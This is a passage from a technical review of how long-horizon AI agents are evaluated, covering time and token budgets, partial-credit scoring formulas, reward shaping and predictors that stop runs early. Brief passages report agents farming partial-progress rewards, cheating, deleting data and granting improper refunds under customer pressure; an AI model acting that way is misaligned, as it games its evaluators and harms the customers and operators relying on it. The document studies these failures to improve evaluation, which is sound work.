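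Agents also differ in how long they choose to work. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 665 runs by the same seven models on the same 36 tasks. The scaffold let agents end a run themselves, and they did so in 66% of runs. The next table gives two rankings of five of the models by how much they gained after the first 5% of the budget. One divides the gain by the time allowed, and the other by the time worked.

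| Model | Median share of budget used | Rank by gain per time allowed | Rank by gain per time worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 95% | 1 | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 100% | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64% | 4 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21% | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21% | 7 | 2 |

Gains usually come fastest at the start, so the last column favours models that stop early. That doesn't explain the whole reversal, because Gemini still ranked first and GPT-5.5 third when the researchers compared all the models between 5% and 20% of the budget.

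Agents often stopped when they could have improved further. Zheng and colleagues compared runs that had stopped with runs of the same model on the same task that had a similar score at that point but continued. The runs that continued gained another 4.8 points on average by the deadline. A score at the deadline therefore depends on both how well an agent works and how long it works before stopping. Restarting agents that quit and keeping their best result reversed the ranking within 4 of the 21 pairs of models. Scores measure something different when the scaffold doesn't let agents stop early, as in *Infrathon*.

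### More short runs or fewer long ones

Because the scaffold resends a growing history at every step, the last hour of a run costs much more than the first. Li and colleagues estimated the spending across all the runs in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*:

| | First hour | Second hour | Third hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of spending | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| Share of solutions | 58% | 21% | 21% |
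| Spending per solution | $90 | about $430 | $708 |

These estimates assume the full price for every resent token. Discounts for repeated text would make the later hours cheaper, but those hours would still yield fewer solutions than the first hour.

At these prices, the money for one three-hour run would pay for five one-hour runs. Whether the shorter runs are a better use of it depends on the agent. GPT-6-astra solved nearly half the tasks, and with one attempt per task, its score has a standard error from luck of up to 5.7 percentage points. Five attempts per task would reduce this to 2.5 points or less. A one-hour limit would remove only two of its solutions, lowering its score by 2.6 points, so five short runs might well estimate its three-hour score better than one long run.

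Replacing one long run per task with five one-hour runs would be a mistake for hy4. It solved 15 tasks, or 19.5%, with a standard error of up to 4.5 points. Five attempts per task would reduce that error to 2 points. But about half its solutions took more than two hours, so a one-hour limit would lower its score by at least nine points, and repeating the short runs would not correct that. An evaluator comparing the two models needs a time limit long enough for the slower one.

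Another option is to give an agent several short attempts and keep the best. Hu and colleagues compared one full-length run with four short runs, each given a quarter of the computing time. The best short run reached 102.6% of the long run's score on tasks that involved a single computation, but only 77.3% on tasks that involved a whole system. The comparison covered only two models and six tasks, but McFadyen and colleagues found a similar pattern. Splitting the token budget across ten attempts began to help at about 219,000 tokens on a set of expert-level questions, but only at 23 to 30 million on a software benchmark. Short attempts work worst when each step builds on earlier ones, which is typical of long-horizon tasks.

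### Choosing a budget and reporting it

The right budget depends on how the evaluator will use the result. For a user who will wait at most an hour, hy4's ninth place is correct. It misleads only if someone reads it as a ranking of what the models can do with more time. An evaluator who wants to know what a well-funded group could achieve needs a much larger budget than one choosing an everyday coding assistant.

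To measure what agents can do with ample time, an evaluator can run a small trial to find out how much time is enough. In the trial, every agent, including the slowest, works on a few tasks of different lengths, well past the planned limit. The evaluator grades the work each time the budget doubles to see where the scores level off and where the agents' ranking stops changing. Tasks that take people much longer than others need larger budgets, or the scores will mostly reflect task length.

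McFadyen and colleagues use a simple test for levelling off. If $y(B)$ is the score in percentage points at the largest budget $B$, the recent rate of improvement is

$$g = \frac{y(B)-y(B/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

This measure of growth is the number of points the agent would gain from a tenfold increase in budget if it kept improving at the same rate. Under the test, a value below 1 counts as weak growth, meaning the agent gained less than 0.3 points over the last doubling of its budget. With five runs on each of 100 tasks, one or two successful runs can decide whether an agent passes the test, so an evaluator should also report a margin of error. A flat curve can have opposite causes. On The Last Ones, the oldest and newest models both levelled off, the oldest probably because it could get no further and the newest because it had already completed most of the exercise.

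An early limit is safest when the trial shows that the agents' order has settled by then and that none of them is still improving much faster than the others. The evaluator should then run some full-length attempts with every agent to check that both conditions hold on the complete set of tasks. A limit that suited last year's models may not suit new ones, since newer models tend to gain more from large budgets.

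Evaluators should report each agent's score at several budgets, ideally as a curve with the budget on a logarithmic scale. Agents can rank differently depending on whether the budget is measured in time, steps, tokens or money, so evaluators should record all four and plot the one that matters most to the reader. Zheng and colleagues also recommend reporting how much of the budget each agent used, its gain per hour worked, and whether the scaffold accepts an agent's decision to stop. Readers also need to know whether the score is for the best version of the agent's work or the last one, and what feedback the agent received during the run.

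## Scoring partial progress so that it tracks the finished result

Pass/fail grading and partial credit can give very different averages for the same finished work, as Li and colleagues found on their reconstruction tasks. The choice matters more partway through a run, when few tasks are complete and nearly all of the score is partial credit. Evaluators disagree about whether unfinished work should earn credit, and those who give it use formulas that can rank the same runs differently.

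### The case for partial credit and the case against it

On hard tasks, pass/fail grading discards most of the information that the runs provide. In the first version of *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, 17 models each attempted 46 tasks, for a total of 782 runs. Only 50 runs reached the pass mark of 0.95, and 241 scored below 0.05. The other 491 made some progress, but pass/fail grading would have given them zero. Neither Kimi K2.6 nor Grok 4.20 solved any tasks, but with partial credit Kimi averaged 0.25 and Grok 0.10, and five of Kimi's runs scored at least 0.75.

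Subtask scores help with diagnosis and also separate near-successes from complete failures. Anthropic gives the example of a customer-support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but doesn't process the refund. That agent is clearly better than one that fails at the first step.

The main argument for grading only the finished result is that users rarely get 80% of the value from 80% of the work. A customer whose refund is only partly processed still has no refund, and a half-migrated database can be worse than one the agent never touched.

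A list of subtasks also tends to describe the approach its author had in mind. Anthropic's guide recommends partial credit but warns against requiring a particular sequence of actions, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers didn't expect. In *SWE-EVO*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) gave agents 48 tasks, each covering all the changes in a software release, and graded only the final code. They thought specifying and grading the changes one at a time would make the tasks more like a series of ordinary bug fixes.

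Agents can also collect credit without getting closer to the goal. This is a particular concern in training, where an agent learns to do whatever raises its score. *T1* (2026), which describes the training of a terminal agent, warns that a reward for partial progress "can in principle be farmed rather than earned". The agent's developers removed tasks whose checks were too weak to confirm that it had reached the goal.

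The objection about routes applies only to checks on the agent's actions. An evaluator can instead give partial credit by checking each requirement against the state the agent leaves, however it got there. The objection about usefulness justifies reporting the pass rate next to the partial score, but not dropping the partial score. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, the two measures ranked the models similarly but not identically (a rank correlation of 0.74).

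### Weights, bonuses and gates

Suppose a coding task has ten target tests, which fail at the start and should pass at the end, and a set of old tests for features that already work. The table shows how five rules would score four runs.

| What the agent does | Pass/fail | Share of target tests passing at the end | Share of target tests ever passed | Completion bonus | Gate on old tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
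| Passes six target tests, then breaks four of them | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Passes nine | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Passes nine but breaks an old feature | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Passes all ten and breaks nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The share of target tests passing at the end is the simplest form of partial credit, and *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) reports it next to pass/fail results. It treats every test as equally important. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* uses a more general formula:

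$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k r_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $r_k$ is the score on subtask $k$, from 0 to 1, and $w_k$ is its weight. The weights are equal by default, but the final subtask can have a larger weight where needed. If an agent completes four preparatory subtasks but not the final one, it scores 0.8 with equal weights. Giving the final subtask a weight of four lowers the score to 0.5.

If an evaluator averages all checks together without setting weights, a requirement with nine checks counts nine times as much as a requirement with one. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, arranges its checks in groups and defines three ways to average them. Suppose one group has a single check, which the agent passes, and another has nine, of which it passes three. The share of groups passed in full is 0.5, the average of the shares passed within each group is 0.67, and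 the share of all checks passed is 0.4.

*TheAgentCompany* (2024), an early benchmark of workplace tasks, adds a bonus for finishing:

$$S = 0.5 \times \frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}} + 0.5 \times F$$

$F$ is 1 if the agent passes every subtask and 0 otherwise. An agent with nine points out of ten scores 0.45 and one with all ten scores 1, so the last point is worth eleven times as much as any other. A finished run therefore always scores higher than an unfinished one, but an agent that finishes no tasks can still average higher than one that finishes some. An agent that earns nine points out of ten on every task averages 0.45, while one that finishes 40% of its tasks and earns no points on the rest averages 0.40. The bonus also doesn't help partway through a run, because it only halves the score of every agent that hasn't finished.

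A gate sets the score to zero when the work fails an essential requirement. Le and colleagues use one in what they call the Fix Rate:

$$\text{Fix Rate} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\text{target tests passed}}{\text{all target tests}} & \text{if every old test still passes} \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The tasks from Le and colleagues have an average of 81 target tests and 793 old ones. An agent that passes 60 of 80 target tests scores 0.75, but it scores 0 if it breaks one old test. Le and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that a valid new release must not break what already works.

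The drawback is that a Fix Rate of zero can mean either that the agent fixed nothing or that it fixed many tests but broke one that used to pass. With one scaffold, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b each solved one of the 48 tasks, but GPT-4.1 had an average Fix Rate of 4.65% and gpt-oss-120b had 2.08%. One success in 48 tasks contributes 2.08%, so gpt-oss-120b scored zero on all the others, and its average doesn't show which kind of zero those were. Evaluators can tell the two apart by also reporting separate results for the tests the agent was meant to fix and the tests that already passed, as Le and colleagues suggest.

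Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *PPT-Eval*, found a hard gate too severe for their 120 PowerPoint tasks. An earlier benchmark, Mind2Web 2, gives zero if the work fails any critical check, and averages the non-critical checks only if it passes all the critical ones. Under that rule, an agent that added the right circle to a diagram but put it in the wrong place would have earned nothing. Gandhi and colleagues subtract a limited penalty instead:

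$$S = \max\{0,\ \bar{s}_{\text{crit}} - 0.3\,(1-\bar{s}_{\text{non}})\}$$

Here $\bar{s}_{\text{crit}}$ and $\bar{s}_{\text{non}}$ are the average scores on the critical and non-critical checks. An agent that passes one of two critical checks and half the non-critical ones gets $0.5 - 0.15 = 0.35$, compared with 0 under the hard gate. If it passes both critical checks and still only half the non-critical ones, it gets 0.85, compared with 0.5 under the older rule.

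To test their scoring, Gandhi and colleagues had people prepare solutions to 30 tasks at four levels of completion, from no progress to perfect. The scores followed the intended levels closely (a rank correlation of 0.77). Writing and checking the criteria for all 120 tasks took people about 150 hours. Other evaluators still use the hard gate, including *CAP* (2026), a benchmark for browser agents that also reports the share of runs with a perfect score.

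The choice between them should depend on how a failure affects the rest of the work. A missing chart leaves the other slides usable, but a payment to the wrong account is a failure even if the receipt is neat. Hard gates work better at the end of a run than in the middle. An agent that is reorganising a program may break old tests for a while, and a gate at a checkpoint during that time would give it zero even if it was about to repair them.

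### Crediting only work that still exists

In the first row of the table, the agent passes six tests and then breaks four of them. A rule that credits every test the agent ever passed gives 0.6, although only two tests pass at the end. Like the curves of best results described earlier, this score makes sense only if someone can go back to the best earlier version of the work; otherwise, the score should be 0.2, the fraction of tests that pass at the end.

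An evaluator grading the current state has to rerun the old checks as well as the newest ones. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) does this for 36 programming problems with a total of 196 stages, without ever showing the agents the tests. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool for searching Python files and later has to extend it to other programming languages. An agent that built Python into every part of the first version has to rewrite its code repeatedly.

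GPT-5.5 had the highest score of the 15 models when the graders ran every test from the current and earlier stages, passing all of them at 29 of the 196 stages (14.8%). It passed all the new tests at 55 stages (28.1%) and all the core tests, which cover what the instructions explicitly mention or show, at 131 (66.8%). Running only the core tests would have given it a score more than four times as high, even though no model solved any problem from start to finish.

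The strictest score doesn't show how often the agent broke working code, because a requirement the agent never met counts as a failure again at every later stage. Orlanski and colleagues therefore report the score on new tests separately.

Rerunning checks still can't reveal an error that none of them covers. In the earlier example of two agents, the one that passed more checks finished with sound work only about half as often as the other, and no reweighting of those checks would have corrected the ranking. The evaluator also needs to test the whole product on cases the agent hasn't seen. In the climate pipeline, the loading script and the drought program could each pass their own check while using different date formats. If four such component checks all pass, the score is 1. Adding a hidden end-to-end test with half the total weight, which the mismatched formats would cause to fail, lowers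 the score to 0.5. But at an early checkpoint, an end-to-end test may fail only because the pipeline isn't complete yet, so it improves the accuracy of the final score more than that of the mid-run score.

### Scoring changes in the state

Researchers who train agents have long faced a version of this problem. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards, and it learns slowly if the only reward comes at the end of a long task. Developers therefore add small bonuses along the way, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer runs or delay finishing. A one-time bonus for a milestone can't add up this way, but it can still change which run scores best.

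Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids these effects, now known as potential-based shaping. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$, called the potential, that gives every state a number, such as the share of tests that pass. The bonus for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

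The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. For a run of limited length it can be set to 1, and the bonuses then add up to

$$[\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + [\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \dots + [\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_{T-1})] = \Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The scores of all states between the first and the last cancel out, so undoing progress subtracts exactly what the progress added. The agent that passes six of ten tests gains 0.6, then loses 0.4 when it breaks four, and ends with 0.2. An agent that keeps breaking and repairing the same test gains nothing overall. If it got 0.1 for each repair and lost nothing for breaking the test, each cycle would add 0.1 to its score.

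Ng and colleagues proved that these bonuses never change which strategy is best for the original task, and that no other kind of bonus can guarantee this without further assumptions about the task.

For runs of limited length, the proof of the guarantee in *HarnessMDP* (2026) requires the potential to be zero at the end. The agent therefore loses all its partial credit by then, and its total differs from the task's own final score only by a constant. If that final score is pass/fail, a run that ends 90% complete gets the same total as one that achieved nothing. The bonuses can guide an agent during training, but they are less useful for evaluation because they give no credit for unfinished work at the end.

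*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) and *Tev* (2026) describe training methods that keep the final potential so that failed runs retain some credit. In *Tev*, the potential reaches 1 only when the agent passes the task's own final check, so a successful run always outscores a failed one.

If unfinished runs keep their partial credit, the score is no longer guaranteed to favour the strategy that finishes most often. Suppose a cautious strategy always gets 80% of the way through a task but never finishes, while a bold one finishes 60% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing. The cautious strategy gets the higher average score, 0.8 to 0.6.

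The method also depends on choosing a good potential. *Tev* criticises scores based only on the share of target tests passed because they don't measure damage to other features. A potential based only on those tests wouldn't fall when the agent broke an old feature.

### Two benchmarks in practice

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* gives partial credit based on the state at the end of a run. A program inside the agent's computer scores each subtask from the files, test results and other evidence the agent has left. Some subtasks are yes/no, such as whether a service responds. Others use a sliding scale. For example, reproducing a published figure within a set tolerance earns full credit, and larger errors earn less. For games, the score can be the share of levels the agent completes. The designers also wrote a reference solution for each professional-style repair task and required it to score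 1.0 on the hidden cases, which shows that a perfect score is possible.

Partial credit revealed a kind of failure that pass/fail grading would have hidden. In 14 runs, the agent chose to stop with a score of at least 0.75 but below the pass mark. Seven models stopped on the same legal task with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* attributes this to agents overestimating how much they have completed. But when seven models stop at nearly the same point, the instructions or the hidden checks may also be unclear. Anthropic describes a grader for another benchmark, CORE-Bench, that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After researchers fixed this and other faults and used a less restrictive scaffold, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95%.

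Tests can't settle whether some kinds of work are good. In *LH-Bench*, Gupta and Chandwani (2026) had agents turn 33 designs from the drawing program Figma into websites, and produce educational videos and presentations. For the websites, they reported two scores, each a weighted average of ratings from 1 to 5. For the output score, a judge model compared screenshots of the website with the original design. For the process score, three judge models read the record of the run and rated how well the agent followed an expert's procedure.

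The procedure lists events that a judge can find in the record, such as the agent saving the design's shared colours and styles in a file before building the page components. The agents received the same procedure as instructions, so they didn't lose points on the process score for failing to follow steps they had never seen. An agent that built a good website in a different order could still lose points.

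Judges agreed more when they used the experts' criteria than when they used criteria written by a language model. Agreement on the same 92 runs rose from 0.46 to 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts' list also had four criteria instead of eight, which may account for part of the improvement. The agent that came last in both sets of judge scores also came last when a human expert compared pairs of finished websites. On individual runs, however, the expert and the judges hardly agreed (0.08 for output and 0.06 for process). Scores like these can help compare agents over many tasks, but an evaluator shouldn't use them to decide whether a particular run is going well.

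### Measures that matter in themselves

Most mid-run scores are useful only as evidence about the final outcome. Other facts about a run matter whatever the outcome, such as unauthorised actions, damage to other people's data and the cost of the run. For example, if an agent deleted a customer's records and restored them from a backup an hour later, a grader that checked only the final state of the database would find nothing wrong.

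Evaluators should count only work that still exists as progress, but they should count every harmful incident, even if the agent later repairs the damage. The number of incidents and the money spent can't fall as a run continues, so a mid-run figure for either is a lower limit on the final one. Progress scores give no such limit because they can fall as well as rise.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators have to examine the full record of an agent's inputs, actions and results. It cites agents that refunded or charged customers more than twice the correct amount. It also points out that a coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error gets the same zero as one that deletes a whole branch of the project.

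The researchers tested the approach on τ-Bench Airline, in which agents serve simulated airline customers and must follow a written policy. Using the records, they found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, including contradictory policies and database errors. Excluding these tasks raised agents' average chance of succeeding five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0%. The exclusions would probably have raised the average somewhat even if the tasks had been sound, because the search began with tasks that nearly every agent had failed. However, the researchers also checked the faults by hand.

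Thirteen of the remaining tasks had customers who pushed the agent to break the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar success rates, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. A company that compared only their success rates would miss this difference.

Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that it doesn't matter how an agent succeeds. They reply that an evaluation should predict how the agent will behave elsewhere, where the same shortcut may not work. A more practical objection is that checking the records is costly and error-prone, because they can run to millions of tokens and the judge models needed to read them make mistakes too. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for one particular behaviour is much easier than doing the task. That is plausible for a deleted branch but less so for subtle errors,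 since Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised only 18% of the runs that had passed the point of no return in the coding study described earlier.

How accurate the judge must be depends on the purpose of the analysis, which is why *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) begins with defining it. When the evaluator is looking for rare, serious incidents, the main danger is missing one, since a person can quickly check a few false alarms. When the evaluator wants to know whether some behaviour affects success, both misses and false alarms can distort the answer. Kirgis and colleagues advise comparing the judge's labels with human labels on runs not used to develop the criteria. The evaluator should then check how often the behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs. For example, if nearly all the cheating is in failed runs, it has done little to inflate the success rate.

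In some work, following the correct procedure is itself a requirement. *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring procedure with checklists that give riskier steps more weight. On one question about a motor race, GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 out of 100 for procedure but gave the wrong answer. GPT-4.1 gave the right answer but scored 84, because it added up the points itself instead of using the required tool. The study covers only 20 questions, but this case shows that neither score can replace the other.

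Combining violations, damage and cost with progress in a single score would let useful work offset violations. With a penalty of 0.1 for each unauthorised action, a run that is 90% complete with one violation would score 0.8, while a clean run that is 70% complete would score 0.7. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting violations, damage and cost separately, and by failing any run with a violation that no amount of useful work would excuse.

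## Stopping runs early on a predicted outcome

Scores for partial progress grade the work an agent has done so far, but an evaluator who wants to avoid paying for the rest of a run needs to predict how it will end. Several research groups have trained predictors on records of past runs. One of these predictors cut agents' steps on a standard benchmark by a quarter while changing their scores by about one percentage point. However, a predictor can be right about most runs by recognising which tasks are hard, and that doesn't help an evaluator decide whether to stop a particular run.

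### How past runs train a predictor

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected more than 21,000 finished runs for *EarlyEval* from three benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified (500 bug reports from open-source projects), TerminalBench (command-line tasks) and Toolathlon (tasks that need many software tools). They cut each run at every step and labelled each prefix with the run's final outcome. A failed 40-step run gives 41 training examples, including the empty prefix before the first step, all labelled as failures. To stop long runs from dominating, they weighted each prefix of a run with $T$ steps by $1/(T+1)$. Each label reflects only how one continuation turned out, so a prefix labelled as a failure may still have had a high prefix value.

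For each prefix, the software computes several hundred numbers, such as how often the agent has repeated an action, how many steps have passed since its last edit, and which errors it has seen. Others summarise the text of the task and the tool output. If the benchmark provides a reference solution, the software also measures how much the agent's work overlaps with it. One classifier uses these numbers to estimate the chance of success, $p_+$, and another uses them to estimate the chance of failure, $p_-$.

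The researchers then calibrate both estimates on runs held back from training. If a predictor is well calibrated, about 95% of the runs to which it gives a 95% chance of success do succeed. After every step, the software compares the estimates with two thresholds, $s$ and $f$:

$$\begin{cases} \text{stop and record a success} & \text{if } p_+ \ge s \\ \text{stop and record a failure} & \text{if } p_- \ge f \\ \text{continue} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

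In one 45-step run, an agent made its only change to the source code at step 23. The change was correct, and the agent spent the remaining steps testing it. Stopping at step 23 would have given the same result in about half the steps.

### What early stopping can save

Shi and colleagues simulated a new agent by training the predictor on all the agents but one and testing it on the one left out. They repeated this for each agent. The table shows the results on SWE-bench Verified with the same threshold for both kinds of call.

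| Threshold | Steps saved | Average error in an agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 63% | 4.1 points |
| 0.90 | 43% | 2.3 points |
| 0.95 | 26% | 1.1 points |
| 0.97 | 17% | 0.6 points |

With a threshold of 0.95, the software stopped 35% of runs early and correctly predicted the outcome of 95% of those. The ranking of the 16 agents barely changed. Across the three benchmarks, the recommended settings cut the number of steps by 13% to 26%, and 89% to 97% of predictions were correct. Predictions of failure were accurate on every benchmark, but predictions of success were reliable only on SWE-bench Verified.

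*Divergent Paths* compares an unfinished run with labelled runs of the same task. Its predictor represents each run as a point and estimates the chance of success from the distances to the average successful run and the average failed run. On complete runs, the within-task AUROC was as high as 0.95. With a threshold of 0.9, the version for unfinished runs stopped 45% of runs on a customer-service benchmark, was right about 84% of those, and saved 20% of steps. On a benchmark of calls to software functions, it stopped 37% of runs, was right about 90% of those, and saved 16% of steps. On medical diagnosis tasks, it did about as well as chance. Many of those diagnoses depend on the agent's prior knowledge, which its recorded actions may not show.

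Predictors can also save money for people who use agents at work. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned small language models as monitors that estimate the chance of failure from an agent's last three steps. A monitor checks the run at step 5 and every three steps after that. The researchers set the threshold for stopping a run so that at most 5% of a set of successful runs would ever have reached it.

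Whether such a monitor pays depends on three quantities. Let $g$ be the share of running costs that stopping avoids, $m$ the cost of monitoring as a share of the original running costs, and $r$ the share of successful runs that the monitor stops by mistake. The cost per solved task, relative to running everything to the end, is

$$\frac{1-g+m}{1-r}$$

This is below 1 only if $g > m + r$. On SWE-bench Verified, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, StopLoss kept 99% of successful runs and lowered the cost per solved task by 4.5%. It stopped only 5% of failed runs, so the saving depended on a few runs. When Liang and colleagues used the larger GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge, its checks cost $33.20, more than the $28.44 cost of running all the tasks without stopping.

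On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of bugs, StopLoss with the same threshold lowered the cost per solved task by 24% but stopped 28% of the runs that would have succeeded. A company might accept solving fewer tasks in exchange for the savings, but an evaluator would measure the agent's success rate as 49% instead of 68%. Successful runs on this benchmark were longer, which gave the monitor more chances to stop each one by mistake.

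Predicted outcomes can also be used to choose among several attempts at the same task. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a judge model compares unfinished attempts, writes criteria that suit the task and the stage of the work, and scores each attempt against them. The judge also gets written lessons from earlier tasks where it ranked attempts wrongly. The researchers call the score Contextual Early Reward.

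The method chose from up to eight attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified. The next table compares the success rates of its choices with those of other selection methods.

| Way of choosing | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 58.6% | 64.5% |
| Best alternative that the researchers tested, after all attempts finish | 63.4% | 69.4% |
| Contextual Early Reward, after up to 60 steps | 67.6% | 71.4% |
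| Perfect choice | 76.2% | 78.6% |

### Telling hard tasks from failing runs

In the earlier Django example, a predictor that used only each task's failure rate had an AUROC of 0.900 across the runs of both tasks, although it couldn't distinguish good runs from bad ones within either task.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues split this pooled AUROC into two parts:

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

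Here $w$ is the share of failure–success pairs in which both runs are by the same agent on the same task. $A_{\text{within}}$ is the AUROC for those pairs, and $A_{\text{cross}}$ is the AUROC for all the others. In the Django example, 18 of the 100 pairs come from the same task, so $w = 0.18$. The predictor gives both runs in each of those pairs the same score, so $A_{\text{within}} = 0.5$. It ranks 81 of the other 82 pairs correctly, so $A_{\text{cross}} = 0.988$. The overall AUROC is $0.18 \times 0.5 + 0.82 \times 0.988 = 0.900$.

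In a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, nearly all pairs consist of runs from different tasks. In the data that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, $w$ was at most 0.07%. Raising $A_{\text{within}}$ from 0.5 to 1 would add less than 0.0004 to the pooled AUROC if $A_{\text{cross}}$ stayed the same. Pooled AUROC therefore barely measures how well a predictor separates good and bad runs of the same task.

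The researchers measured both kinds of AUROC on four collections of repeated runs. The largest has 80,036 runs by three Llama 3 models on coding tasks:

| What the predictor uses | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The same agent's failure rate on the task in other runs | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| First 2 steps of the run | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 steps | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 steps | 0.722 | 0.599 |
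| First 20 steps | 0.746 | 0.653 |

A predictor given only a task's domain and difficulty level had a pooled AUROC of 0.826 on a collection covering ten domains. Predictors that used the content of the runs reached only 0.73 to 0.75. An evaluator who chose by pooled AUROC would pick the first predictor, which can't detect a failing run because it uses no information from the run.

Shi and colleagues' published software had the same weakness on 67,074 runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B, with the test tasks kept out of training. Its pooled AUROC was as high as 0.72 before the agent had taken any steps, when within-task AUROC can only be 0.500. Within-task AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.52 over the first five steps and still below 0.58 at the end of the run. StopLoss's AUROC of 0.56 to 0.62 is also hard to interpret, because each agent attempted each task only once, so all the comparisons were between different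 tasks.

### When a run starts to reveal its outcome

Early in a run, the predictors that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested mostly had a within-task AUROC between 0.50 (chance) and 0.55. Predictions improved later in the run for some agents. Among Llama runs that lasted at least ten steps, AUROC rose from 0.509 after one step to 0.598 after ten. Both figures cover the same runs, so the rise did not come from short runs dropping out. For Qwen3-Coder, AUROC stayed near 0.50 even after 20 steps.

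Weaker agents' failures were easier to predict. Across 17 models, within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest and only 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. Weaker agents may fail in more visible ways, such as repeating the same error, but the models also differ in other respects. A monitor that works on a small, cheap model may therefore be useless on a leading one.

In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activations and report that the classifiers predict failure from the first round of interaction. The evaluator chooses what share of successful runs to keep, and the method sets its stopping thresholds accordingly. When the target was 90%, the share actually kept stayed close to it.

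When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained similar classifiers on two other models doing coding tasks, the average within-task AUROC was 0.509 for one and 0.513 for the other. For the second model, the data ruled out an early value of about 0.554 or higher. The studies used different models and tasks, so both results could be correct. A monitor could meet a target of keeping 90% of all successes and still stop every run on the hard tasks, if those tasks produce 10% of the successes.

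*Divergent Paths* may get better results because it has examples of successful and failed runs of the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues kept all runs of a test task out of training, so their predictors had to recognise failure on an unfamiliar task. However, *Divergent Paths* reports accuracy for unfinished runs rather than within-task AUROC, and if 90% of a task's runs succeed, always predicting success is 90% accurate.

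Predictions made partway through a run can be weak even when they draw on earlier runs of the same tasks. In a separate training experiment, Yao and colleagues used earlier runs with known results to write criteria for each task, then scored new runs after at most 40 steps. When one run of a task passed and another failed, the scores put them in the right order 60.9% of the time. That is close to the within-task AUROC for Llama runs after 10 to 20 steps.

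### Why a checkpoint at 25% of a run leaks the answer

Researchers often test predictors on the first 25% or 50% of each run, but those points can't be located during a live run because its final length is still unknown. At the 25% mark, a ten-step prefix must come from a 40-step run and a 30-step prefix from a 120-step run, so the length of the prefix reveals the final length. Since an agent's failed runs tend to be longer than its successful ones, the prefix length also partly reveals whether the run failed.

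Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured the effect by rebuilding an earlier predictor called Automata. Its AUROC was 0.630 at the 25% mark but only 0.566 at a fixed step that gave it about as much of each run as input. Predicting from a run's final length alone gave 0.614. Evaluators should therefore test predictors at fixed numbers of steps or tokens.

### How good a monitor must be before stopping pays

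Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested which kind of prediction is more useful by simulating agents that tried to solve as many different tasks as possible within a fixed token budget. Each time a strategy chose a task, the simulation drew one of that task's recorded runs at random and subtracted the tokens used from the budget.

With a budget of 2 million tokens, a strategy that used another model's results to choose tasks likely to succeed solved 162 tasks, while taking tasks in turn solved 53. A strategy with perfect knowledge of the success rates would have solved 173.

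Stopping runs helped much less. In tests with the second model, a strategy that only stopped unpromising runs solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than one that chose tasks by their chance of success. Adding the monitor to the better strategy lowered the average number of solved tasks by 0.6 to 4.2, which could be due to chance.

The researchers then simulated better monitors to see how accurate one would have to be after five steps to help. The threshold was a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. The real monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55. On the Qwen3-Coder runs, even a perfect monitor didn't help until the budget reached 25 million tokens. With a small budget, the strategy already selects tasks that use few tokens and usually succeed, which probably leaves few failures to stop early.

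These thresholds apply to stopping after five steps. A monitor that waits longer can predict the outcome more reliably, but stopping the run then saves fewer tokens. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues point to a system called FailFast–RestartSmart, which can't raise an alarm in the first 20 steps and also tracks progress on tests. It reduced token use by 15% to 20% while wrongly flagging 5% of the runs that would have succeeded.

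### Calibration on agents the predictor has never seen

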